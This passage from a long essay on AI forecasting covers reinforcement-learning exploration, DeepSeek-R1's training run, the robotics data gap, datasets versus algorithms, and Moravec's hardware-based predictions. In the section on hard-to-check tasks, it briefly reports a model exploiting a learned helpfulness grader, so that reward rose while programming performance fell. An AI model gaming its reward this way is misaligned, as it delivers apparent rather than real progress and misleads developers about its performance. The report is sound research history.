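where $r_i$ is the reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If two of the 16 answers are right, each scores about 2.65 and each wrong answer about −0.38. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

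The table applies this to a run of 332,800 questions, the number in the DeepSeek run described below. It assumes that every question is equally hard and that the policy has not yet improved.

| Success rate of the starting policy | Chance of a success in 16 tries | Questions with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 62 million | 0.005 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 62,500 | 5 |
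| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 5,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 49,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 271,000 |

The worst policy would probably go the whole run without a single success. Board games avoid this problem because a program can play against itself, and one player usually wins even when both move at random. Elsewhere, researchers have tried starting with easy problems or giving extra reward for unfamiliar behaviour. Some reward a language model if any of several attempts succeeds, but *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) points out that the model still can't learn anything until at least one attempt succeeds.

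### What OpenAI's plan of 2016 lacked

In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a standard collection of games and other practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and then Universe, which was meant to turn ordinary computer use into a similar game. Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* describes the plan as turning all digital worlds into practice environments and then solving them with clever algorithms. OpenAI did well at the video game Dota and at controlling a robotic hand, but it came nowhere near solving web navigation, and a program trained in one domain could not work in another. Karpathy, who worked on a Universe agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that the project had come far too early.

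Yao thinks the missing input was prior knowledge, which language models acquire in pretraining. A policy built on a language model can infer from the label that a "Search" button probably starts a search, whereas a policy that starts out random can learn this only by clicking.

Reinforcement learning needed a language model to produce a capable web agent, but few people in 2015 would have listed one among the inputs it needed. They would more likely have named faster chips, better simulators and better algorithms. All of these arrived without producing such an agent, so a forecaster who tracked them would have been too optimistic. A forecaster who simply expected more computing power to help in some unforeseen way would have been closer to the truth, because pretraining used computing power to create the language model.

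### One training run in detail

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an unusually full account of such a run. The run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion connections, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active connection per token, pretraining took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, seven million times AlexNet's training compute. No laboratory could have afforded to train this starting policy in 2015, even if somebody had thought of it.

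The team gave the model no worked examples, but asked it for reasoning followed by an answer and rewarded correct answers in the right format. Each of 10,400 updates used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, raised its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. If the model began with about the same 15.6% chance of answering each training question correctly, it would have answered 93% of them correctly at least once in 16 attempts before any of this training.

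All the checking was automatic. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in Nature, lists the questions in its supplement:

| Type of question | Number | How the program checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Comparison with the known answer |
| Programming contests | 17,000 | Hidden test cases |
| Bugs in real software | 8,000 | The software's own tests |
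| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | Comparison with the right option |
| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | Various automatic checks |

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily determine whether they were correct. For some programming contest problems, the official tests were not public, so the team had an older language model write programs that generated tests. The team then discarded tests that rejected correct solutions and kept those that caught faulty ones. Language models therefore helped check solutions as well as providing the starting policy.

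During training the answers grew longer, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times more frequent. Accuracy jumped after 8,200 updates, when the team doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for 198 hours, which would have cost about $202,000 to rent, excluding the much larger cost of the base model.

### How much depended on the base model

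DeepSeek had first tried the same training on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion connections. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32 billion connections or more did improve.

Size was not the only factor, though. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on the AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. This fits the arithmetic of exploration, which depends on how often the starting policy is right. A theoretical paper, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified class of models, where efficient exploration depends on coverage, meaning the extent to which the pretrained model's possible answers already include near-optimal ones.

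One objection is that DeepSeek's base model may have picked up its reasoning from other companies' models. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in the pretraining text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that the researchers told referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. The Qwen result is better evidence than this denial, because the Qwen model came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model.

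Researchers also dispute whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new or only makes it produce its best existing answers more often. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) treats this as an open question and calls the second possibility "sharpening". Even if training does nothing more than sharpen, it is hard to get the same benefit by asking an ordinary model more often. Taking a majority vote over 64 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

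### An old method and two newer ones that failed

The algorithm was mostly old. GRPO is a simplified form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. It keeps PPO's limit on how far a single update can change the policy, but drops the second network that PPO trains to predict the eventual reward partway through an attempt. GRPO instead compares the 16 answers with one another, which saves memory and computing time.

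DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion connections. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings, but it came close to GRPO after the team changed one setting so that it relied on the actual result instead of its own predictions. A laboratory with a strong enough base model and a good set of checkable questions could therefore probably have trained a reasoning model with PPO, the 2017 method, at somewhat greater expense.

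Two more elaborate methods worked less well for DeepSeek. The team tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. It also tried the kind of tree search that had worked for the Go program AlphaGo. But there are far more ways to continue a text than a game of Go, and the team could not train a network to judge unfinished answers well enough to guide the search. A forecaster in 2023 who judged methods by their sophistication might well have preferred these two. DeepSeek says the key to drawing out what pretrained models can already do is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power.

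### The gain in compute terms

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by Epoch AI in 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much reasoning training improved language models. For each reasoning model, they calculated a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pretraining compute the ordinary model it was probably built on would have needed to reach the same benchmark score. They based this on a curve fitted to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of ordinary models in the same family.

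On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about ninefold. The estimated gain of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about tenfold, with a range of 1-fold to 100-fold. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train. A tenfold gain is larger than the 7.2-fold gain that Ho's earlier study attributed to the transformer, but far smaller than the extrapolated figure of 352.

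The estimate is rough because Ho and Berg had few models to work with and had to guess which base model each reasoning model came from. They also attribute about half of Claude's gain to longer answers rather than to the training. Extended reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so users pay for part of the improvement with every question. The estimate covers only the first reasoning models and does not measure the rate of progress of those from 2026.

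Reinforcement learning had room to grow quickly because developers had used so little compute for it. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, most language models until about September 2024 used around 100 times more compute for pretraining than for all the training that followed.

### Tasks that are hard to check

About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning. Models hardly improved at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect that some tasks benefit more partly because their answers are easier to check, but that can't explain all the differences. On a test of open-ended, creative answers, the reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that probably used more training compute.

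When no rule can check an answer, developers can train another model to grade it, but the model being graded may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. DeepSeek saw this happen with a model that graded helpfulness, as the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The company therefore used this kind of reward only in the last 400 updates when it trained the final R1 model.

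Slow checks are another obstacle to reinforcement learning. In early 2025 DeepSeek had done little of it on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate. Developers have since paid for more practice material. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mentions Mechanize, a start-up that builds difficult training environments out of real software, and reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Forethought thinks skills learned through reinforcement learning still carry over to other tasks only to a fairly limited extent. If so, developers may need separate environments for many kinds of work.

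### The 100,000-year data gap in robotics

Reinforcement learning on physical tasks needs the same inputs, but they are much harder to supply.

| Input | Mathematics and code | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Pretrained language model | Models trained on limited robot data |
| Attempts | Fast, and many in parallel | In real time, or in an inaccurate simulator |
| Checking | Known answers and software tests | Often a person or a special sensor |

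With enough robots, the number of attempts would be manageable. If each took a minute, the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's run would take one robot ten years but 100 robots only 37 days. However, somebody would have to put the objects back after each attempt and judge whether it had succeeded. Getting a good starting policy is a bigger problem, because web text contains many descriptions of cups but not the motor commands for picking one up.

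*Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), an editorial in Science Robotics by the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, estimated the shortage of robot training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of robot data, combining video with motor commands, covered about one year. That set took less than a year to collect, so at the same rate, matching the vision-language data would take up to about 100,000 years.

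The first half of the estimate is easy to check. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute without a break, reading DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 84,000 years. The figure is a good measure of the shortage in 2025 but a poor forecast of how long it will last, because the second half of the estimate assumes that collection never speeds up. If the total collected doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years, and if it grew tenfold every year, in five. Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models do.

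Goldberg considers three common ways to get more data. People can steer robots by remote control, but this is slow. Simulators work well for flying, walking and backflips, but not for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers cannot yet recover precise finger movements from it.

Goldberg prefers to put robots to work now and collect data from them. To make them reliable enough, he would combine learned models with conventional engineering, which uses separate modules based on geometry and physics that engineers can test individually. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Waymo's robot taxis also gather data as they work. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, and data about packages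 may not help a robot to cook. Consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson, he expects methods that rely on data alone to win eventually, and he disagrees mainly with people who expect this soon.

### The debate in Science Robotics

In the same issue, *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) summarised a debate Goldberg had moderated that May at a robotics conference in Atlanta. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* gives the main arguments.

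Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued that data would be decisive. Rus said that clean physical models fail outside controlled settings, and that nobody can write down from first principles how to fold laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that cored and sliced apples of different sizes and firmness. As its team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously had to program. This is the most useful evidence for the importance of data because the improvement came from adding more of it, though kitchen tasks are a narrow test.

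Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't", a risk that matters most where failures can hurt people. Billard argued that language is a misleading precedent because real-world robot data is scarce and physical tasks vary without limit. Park thought known principles of motion and force could guide which data to collect. Animesh Garg favoured combining physical models with data, citing robots that were trained only on raw data and struggled with unusual cases a physical model could have predicted.

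Much of the disagreement is about timing. A robot that uses known physics needs less data, which gives it an advantage if data is scarce for the next decade. That advantage should shrink as data accumulates. Tedrake was on the data side, but he said that solving robotics may take decades and will probably need both approaches.

### Robots in 2026

Robots have improved fastest where simulators are accurate. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a Beijing competition in 2026, while the fastest the year before took more than 20. Better motors presumably helped too, but running has improved faster than handling objects, as Goldberg's account would predict.

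Robots have also improved at handling objects, but more slowly. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 household challenges, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. Within three and a half months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. Its robots succeeded on 52% of attempts and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, the team recorded 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data. In January 2026 Holson published harder challenges, including making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them.

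A policy that succeeds half the time is an excellent starting point for trial and error. For tasks like the sock, a few hours of demonstrations may already be enough to produce one. Policies that work across thousands of different objects and homes are scarce, as are easy ways to reset and check each attempt.

Newer models need fewer demonstrations. In August 2026 the company Generalist announced one that could complete a new task after a single human demonstration. Soon afterwards Skild AI said the same of its S1 model, for tasks of up to ten minutes. These are company announcements, and the robots' success rate matters as much as whether they can do a task at all. But if the results hold up widely, they suggest that robot models are starting to resemble language models, which need a lot of data in pretraining and then very little for each new task.

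Robots at work in 2026 still do narrow jobs. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, a robot made by Galbot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, though the company says newer installations are twice as fast. Each new product required five minutes of training. Agility Robotics keeps its humanoids in enclosures away from people. 1X planned to put robots in homes by the end of the year, but not in homes with young children.

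More data would not remove every obstacle. Some of Agility's robots began to fall over when they crouched, because thousands of steps had flexed a circuit board until a cable came loose. Robots also overheat, and current models have trouble keeping track of long jobs. In 2026, Waymo ran driverless taxis in 11 cities. About a decade earlier, other companies had predicted that driverless cars would be common by 2021. A forecaster who tracked only robot data could also predict success too early if reliability turned out to be the next bottleneck.

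### Data for ordinary jobs

In a September 2026 analysis, Forethought considers whether a shortage of training data will stop AI from learning most of the jobs in the economy. It assumes that AI systems will first take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Forethought expects the resulting systems to discover how to learn from no more examples than a person needs.

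In that case the data required would be modest. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience per job. Forethought argues that the new ways of learning should transfer to physical work even if they come from digital tasks. The same learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go, and the transformer spread from text to images, sound and robot control.

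At this stage, Forethought worries most that companies might refuse to share their data, since it often gives them an advantage over competitors. It suggests that an AI developer could pay more than the data is worth to the company, or train a system that only that company may use. Employees might still resist recording their work to train the AI that will replace them. Even so, Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the intelligence explosion.

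A stronger objection is that the efficient way of learning does not exist yet and may not arrive as Forethought expects. Forethought says it is unclear how much less data language models need than they used to. It also concedes that if better algorithms depend on ever-larger training runs, a shortage of computing power "could very plausibly block" the explosion. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale makes this a serious possibility. Forethought classes this as a compute bottleneck, not a data bottleneck, but it would still undermine the conclusion about jobs. Without the efficient way of learning, 300 years of recordings is only about a three-hundredth of what Goldberg estimates vision-language models learn from. The recordings might still be enough if pretrained models can learn most jobs from a few demonstrations, as Generalist and Skild report for short physical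 tasks.

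## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of these ideas succeeded only after something else became available, but what was missing varied from case to case. The table lists what came last before each idea succeeded. "Idea" marks the cases in which the chips and data were already good enough and a new method came last.

| Idea and its date | Last thing to arrive | Payoff | Was anyone tracking it? |
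|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1986 | GPUs that were easy to program, from 2006 | 2009–2010 | Many tracked chip speed, few with neural networks in mind |
| Convolutional networks, 1989 | Idea: better training methods, combined with GPUs and ImageNet | 2012 | A few groups |
| Next-word prediction, 1948 | Computing power for large neural networks | 2019–2020 | Yes, as a trend in chips |
| Transformer, 2017 | Idea: the design itself, which the chips of 2012 could have run | 2017, and more as compute grew | No |
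| Automatic differentiation, 1964 | Free frameworks that ran on GPUs | From 2008 | Hardly anyone |
| Symbolic AI as a route to general intelligence, 1950s | Nothing missing by its supporters' own account | None | Yes, closely |
| Computer-checked proofs, late 1960s | Language models that could write proofs | 2024–2026 | No |
| Reinforcement learning by policy gradients, 1992 | Pretrained language models | 2024 | Hardly anyone |

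The waits range from zero to about 70 years, so an idea's age is a poor guide to when it will succeed. In none of these cases was a dataset the last piece to arrive. ImageNet was released three years before AlexNet, and a trillion words of web text were available more than a decade before GPT-3. But deciding what came last takes some judgement. GPT-3, for example, needed the transformer as well as computing power. Robots that handle objects have no row in the table because they have only partly succeeded, and roboticists disagree about what is missing.

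### Wissner-Gross's comparison

The computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross came to a different view in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for the website Edge. For each of six well-known successes, he looked up how old the main algorithm and dataset were at the time.

| Success | Algorithm and its age in years | Dataset and its age in years |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 |
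| Deep Blue's chess victory over Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, 0 |
| Watson's win at the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 | 8.6 million documents, from Wikipedia and elsewhere, 1 |
| GoogLeNet's near-human object recognition, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 | ImageNet contest images, 4 |
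| DeepMind's program for 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 |

The averages are

$$\frac{10+14+17+20+25+23}{6} \approx 18.2 \qquad \frac{3+6+0+1+4+2}{6} \approx 2.7$$

so the algorithms were nearly seven times as old as the datasets (Wissner-Gross rounds this to six). He suggested that datasets might have been what held these successes back, and that the necessary algorithms often already exist in the literature. If so, deliberately building good datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold. He also used the idea to make a forecast of his own.

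The arithmetic is right, and the six cases show that an algorithm can be published a decade or more before anyone gets a famous result from it. They are much weaker evidence that data was the bottleneck.

Researchers often release new datasets, so the newest one is usually recent when a breakthrough happens, whatever caused the breakthrough. Souza and colleagues give dates for several well-known image datasets, including Caltech-101 (2003), 80 Million Tiny Images (2006), ImageNet (2009) and COCO (2015). A date picked at random between 2003 and 2015 falls, on average, 2.25 years after the most recent of these releases before it. This is about the delay Wissner-Gross found, though it depends only on when the datasets were released.

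He also had to decide, knowing the outcome, which dataset was the key one and when it became available. He counted Watson's documents as one year old because of an update the year before, but Wikipedia had existed for ten years. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as the result, which may only mean that the team collected text when it was ready to use it. GPT-3's delay would also be zero if we dated its text from when OpenAI assembled it, but about 14 years if we dated it from when Google had as much text. The Atari "dataset" is a set of games in which a program generates its own experience by playing, so the amount of data depends largely on computing power.

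Wissner-Gross does the opposite with the algorithms, dating them by a much older method that they built on. He dates GoogLeNet by the convolutional network, but it also built on AlexNet, which was two years old and so newer than the contest images.

The comparison leaves out hardware. Nvidia launched the graphics cards later used to train AlexNet in late 2010, after the ImageNet contest had begun, so by the same reasoning chips would have been the bottleneck in 2012. The omission is more serious for Deep Blue because, as Hooker notes, chess was one of the few tasks for which companies would sponsor specialised hardware.

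The AI researcher Jack Morris made a similar argument in 2025, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. In his account, four advances each made a source of data usable: AlexNet did this for ImageNet, transformers for the web, training on people's ratings for human judgement, and reasoning models for automatic checkers. But the web existed long before the transformer. If a new method makes old data usable, then the method came last, and the example is evidence for the importance of ideas.

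Morris's better evidence is that a group spent about a year adjusting a language model of a different design until it did about as well as the original transformer when trained on the same data. Morris takes this as a sign that a dataset limits what any method can learn from it. But the group might just have stopped once it had caught up, and either way this is a single comparison.

### What a fair sample would need

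Both lists contain only successes. They tell us how often a breakthrough had a new dataset behind it, and a forecaster needs to know how often a new dataset leads to a breakthrough, compared with how often breakthroughs happen without one:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{breakthrough} \mid \text{new dataset})}{P(\text{breakthrough} \mid \text{no new dataset})}$$

Suppose 100 research problems get a large new dataset and 100 similar ones don't. If there are breakthroughs on six problems in the first group and one in the second within five years, the ratio of the two breakthrough rates is six, and new datasets help predict breakthroughs. If there are six in each group, the ratio is one, and new datasets don't help. Someone who collected only the six successes from the first group could not tell which of these was the case.

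Many datasets never feature in accounts of AI breakthroughs. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found 4,384 datasets on Papers With Code, a website that catalogued machine-learning research. Even a hundred breakthroughs, each with its own dataset, would account for only about 2% of them. Researchers concentrate on a few favourites. The paper measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if all datasets get equal use and one if a single dataset gets all of it. By 2020 the typical research area had a coefficient of 0.60, nearly as unequal as incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

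These figures are a rough denominator at best. Many of the datasets exist to test programs rather than train them, and nobody expected a breakthrough from them. How often a dataset is used is also a poor measure of its worth, because researchers choose famous datasets partly so that others will take their results seriously.

Some large datasets got plenty of attention without producing anything comparable to AlexNet. The Netflix Prize of 2006 offered $1 million for better predictions from about 100 million film ratings. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, 5,169 teams sent in 44,014 entries over nearly three years. The contest greatly stimulated research on recommending films and products but did not change the rest of AI.

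80 Million Tiny Images is a closer comparison with ImageNet. It had more than five times as many pictures and appeared three years earlier. But it collected them automatically by searching for 53,464 nouns on search engines, and nobody checked the results. Krizhevsky complained in 2009 that it was hard to use for recognising objects because it lacked reliable labels, which is why Hinton's group had students relabel a small part of it to create CIFAR-10. A forecaster who looked only at the number of pictures would have expected the breakthrough too early.

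A fair sample would start from a list fixed before the results were known, such as every method presented at one conference in 1995 or every dataset in a catalogue on a certain day. Researchers would define success and record which inputs each idea's supporters thought it lacked at the time. They would then follow every entry for decades and keep those that had not yet succeeded, since an idea that has not succeeded after 20 years may still do so after 30. I know of no such study of AI ideas.

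A study of ordinary computer algorithms comes closest. MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* describes how researchers reconstructed the history of 113 families of algorithms that textbooks treat as most important, whether or not they had improved much. VentureBeat's *Improved algorithms may be more important for AI performance than faster hardware* reports that on large problems 43% of the families improved at least as fast as Moore's law. A list of famous algorithms might have left out many of the other 57%. Textbooks also favour successful ideas, so even this sample is somewhat biased towards them, and few of the study's lessons apply directly to neural networks.

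### Inputs also follow success

Besides selection, another difficulty is that a successful idea attracts money, chips and data, so an input may grow because the idea is working. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to Moore's law, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Over ten years, the older rate gives a 50-fold increase and the newer one a million-fold increase.

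Chips improved far more slowly than that. Developers bought more of them and ran them for longer, largely because neural networks had started to give results worth paying for. A forecaster in 2010 who extended the old trend from its end point of $2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP would have expected about $10^{16}$ FLOP in 2020. GPT-3 used 30 million times that amount. The price of computing was fairly predictable, but how much people spent on it depended on whether the idea worked.

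The timing does not show which came first. Sevilla and colleagues found no sharp break, and their results barely change if the faster trend starts in 2012 instead of 2010. They also studied milestone systems, so the trend describes successful projects rather than typical ones.

The origin of Google's TPU is clearer. Google built the chip after neural networks had succeeded at speech recognition. Jouppi and colleagues recount that in 2013 Google concluded it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising the speech. It designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months.

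Others then invested in similar chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that Intel spent billions of dollars on two chip start-ups within four months of Google's announcement in May 2016, and that investors put $1.5 billion into 45 start-ups over 18 months. This is Google's own account of its influence, and its rivals could see the demand for such chips without its example. Nvidia's business, once gaming chips, has changed even more. In 2012 the company was worth less than $10 billion, according to Understanding AI. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 93% of it from data-centre products that AI developers order.

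By-products are therefore better evidence than purpose-built inputs that inputs cause progress. Gamers paid for faster graphics chips before 2010, and people filled the web with text, for reasons unrelated to neural networks, so the success of neural networks can't explain why these inputs existed. CIFAR-10 is at the other extreme, because Hinton's group made it for its own research, and the group's belief in neural networks motivated both the dataset and the network. ImageNet falls in between. Li built it to advance computer vision, but not for neural networks, so it was not a response to their success.

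Chips built for a winning idea also put its rivals at a disadvantage, as in Hooker's hardware lottery. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips optimised for transformers may disadvantage text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds. Chipmakers have good reason to be cautious about new designs. Hooker estimated in 2020 that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, an investment that pays off only if the use lasts more than three years. *First Tragedy, then Parse* notes that researchers can help create a market for unusual hardware by writing software for it. But they first have to persuade someone to try the software, which is hard when the idea has no results yet.

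### How visible the inputs were in advance

Growth in computing power per dollar was the easiest input to foresee, and the growth of the web was not much harder. Both depended on many companies and millions of users, so no single failure could have stopped them. A forecaster could extend either trend without knowing which AI ideas would benefit from it.

ImageNet, WordNet and CUDA depended on particular people. Nobody in 2006 could have predicted ImageNet by extrapolating from trends, though anyone could read about it after 2009. It could easily have failed, since Li's lab spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances" finishing it. A careful forecaster who knew nothing about Li might still have expected this kind of input, a large set of labelled photographs, by around 2010, because pictures were plentiful online, Mechanical Turk labour was cheap, and several groups were already building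 collections.

Pretrained language models were different because almost nobody working on reinforcement learning or proof checkers had listed them as something those fields lacked, and there was no trend to extend. Datasets show a milder version of the same problem, since a dataset may be visible when its most important use is not. Koch and colleagues found that in more than half of the research areas they studied, at least 57.8% of dataset uses involved a dataset made for a different task. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images used a dataset designed for that purpose.

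### What ideas contributed

An input can also go unused until someone knows how to use it. In autumn 2008 Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, took a course at Princeton that left him thinking neural networks were a backwater. Li's team was assembling ImageNet in the same building, and CUDA was two years old. Most of what neural networks needed was available within a few years, but other methods still won the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011.

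In Communications of the ACM, Jitendra Malik, the former sceptic, credits rectified linear units as well as "big data" and "big computation". Measured rates of progress support this view. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that better algorithms for image recognition had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a rate not much slower than the growth in compute itself.

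It is sometimes hard to say whether an advance came from an idea or from data. In 2001 computer programs became good at finding faces in photographs, and three algorithms did about equally well. The computer scientist Alexei Efros, whose talk Mihai reports, attributes the breakthrough to better data, because researchers had realised that the programs also needed pictures without faces. He jokes that "we prefer to credit our own cleverness". But such pictures had never been scarce. Researchers just hadn't known they needed them, and most people would call that realisation an idea.

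Hooker quotes the line that being too early is the same as being wrong, and to a forecaster the two do look the same at first. In 2000, neural networks did badly on large photographs, and symbolic AI did badly at understanding ordinary life. Supporters of each could say that their idea needed more resources. Far larger tests were needed to find out that this was true of neural networks but not of symbolic AI.

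Small tests offer some clues. LeCun's digit reader kept improving with more training images, whereas Cyc outgrew its planned size without starting to learn on its own, and deeper capsule networks were no more accurate than shallow ones. A method that improves steadily as its inputs grow deserves more patience than one that doesn't. But this test would have missed some ideas. For example, a 2016 reinforcement-learning agent for web pages would almost never have completed a task even with ten times more practice.

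## Forecasts made by counting hardware

Methods are hard to judge from small tests, so some forecasters have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive without judging methods. They estimate how much computing a human brain does, then work out when computers will do as much. Hans Moravec began doing this in the 1970s as a student at Stanford. His adviser, John McCarthy, who had helped found AI as a field, thought computers were already good enough and the ideas were missing.

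McCarthy held the usual view that AI was limited more by people's ideas than by hardware. According to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, whose opening pages the roboticist Rodney Brooks presumes McCarthy wrote, the major obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, not a lack of machine capacity. McCarthy used to joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, as Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

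### A challenge about one photograph

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, argued that laboratory computers were about a million times too slow. The eye handles about ten images per second, and Moravec estimated that the visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to each. That makes 10,000 operations on a million-pixel image every second. The PDP-10, the standard AI computer, needed 160 seconds for one, so it was too slow by a factor of

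$$10{,}000 \times 160 = 1.6\ \text{million}$$

McCarthy replied 17 days later in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on a computer a billion times faster. He thought existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough, but granted that the shortest path "may well include" Moravec's millionfold increase.

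McCarthy also proposed a way to test whether speed was all that was missing. If it was, a slow computer should be able to understand a single picture, given enough time. On Moravec's figures, 1,000 operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about two days. A newer PDP-10 would need nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, yet nobody had a program that could understand a picture.

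Modern networks show that McCarthy was half right. AlexNet needs about 1.4 billion operations to name the object in a photograph. A 1976 computer doing a million operations per second could have finished in under half an hour, if it had the network's weights on disk. But training AlexNet, which is how its weights are found, would have taken about 15,000 years on the same computer. Neither McCarthy nor Moravec counted the computing needed for training.

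Moravec did see that slow computers hold up research. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) describes a program that steered a vehicle with a television camera and took several minutes per picture. Comparing two versions of the program took hours. Many promising changes would have made it 10 or 100 times slower, so he could not reasonably try them.

McCarthy still held in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough for human-level AI, and that nobody could predict when it would arrive because it required new fundamental ideas. In a set of slides, his estimate was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He also denied that another thousandfold increase in speed, or bigger neural networks, would be enough. Bigger networks have since achieved far more than he expected, but they also needed new ideas such as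 the transformer.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec later based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times per second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

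$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9\ \text{instructions per second}$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$ operations per second for the whole brain. In the 1980s Moravec had scaled up by number of neurons instead of volume and got $10^{13}$. His essay *The Universal Robot* equates that figure to 10,000 Cray 2 supercomputers.

Moravec then extended the falling price of computing to the point where such a machine would be affordable.

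| When he made the estimate | Operations per second | Machine and expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | $10^{12}$ | A few billion dollars and an effort like the Apollo programme, in about ten years |
| 1978 | $10^{12}$ | $1 million, in about ten years |
| Mid-1980s | $10^{13}$ | $10,000, by about 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | $10^{14}$ | $1,000, by about 2030 |

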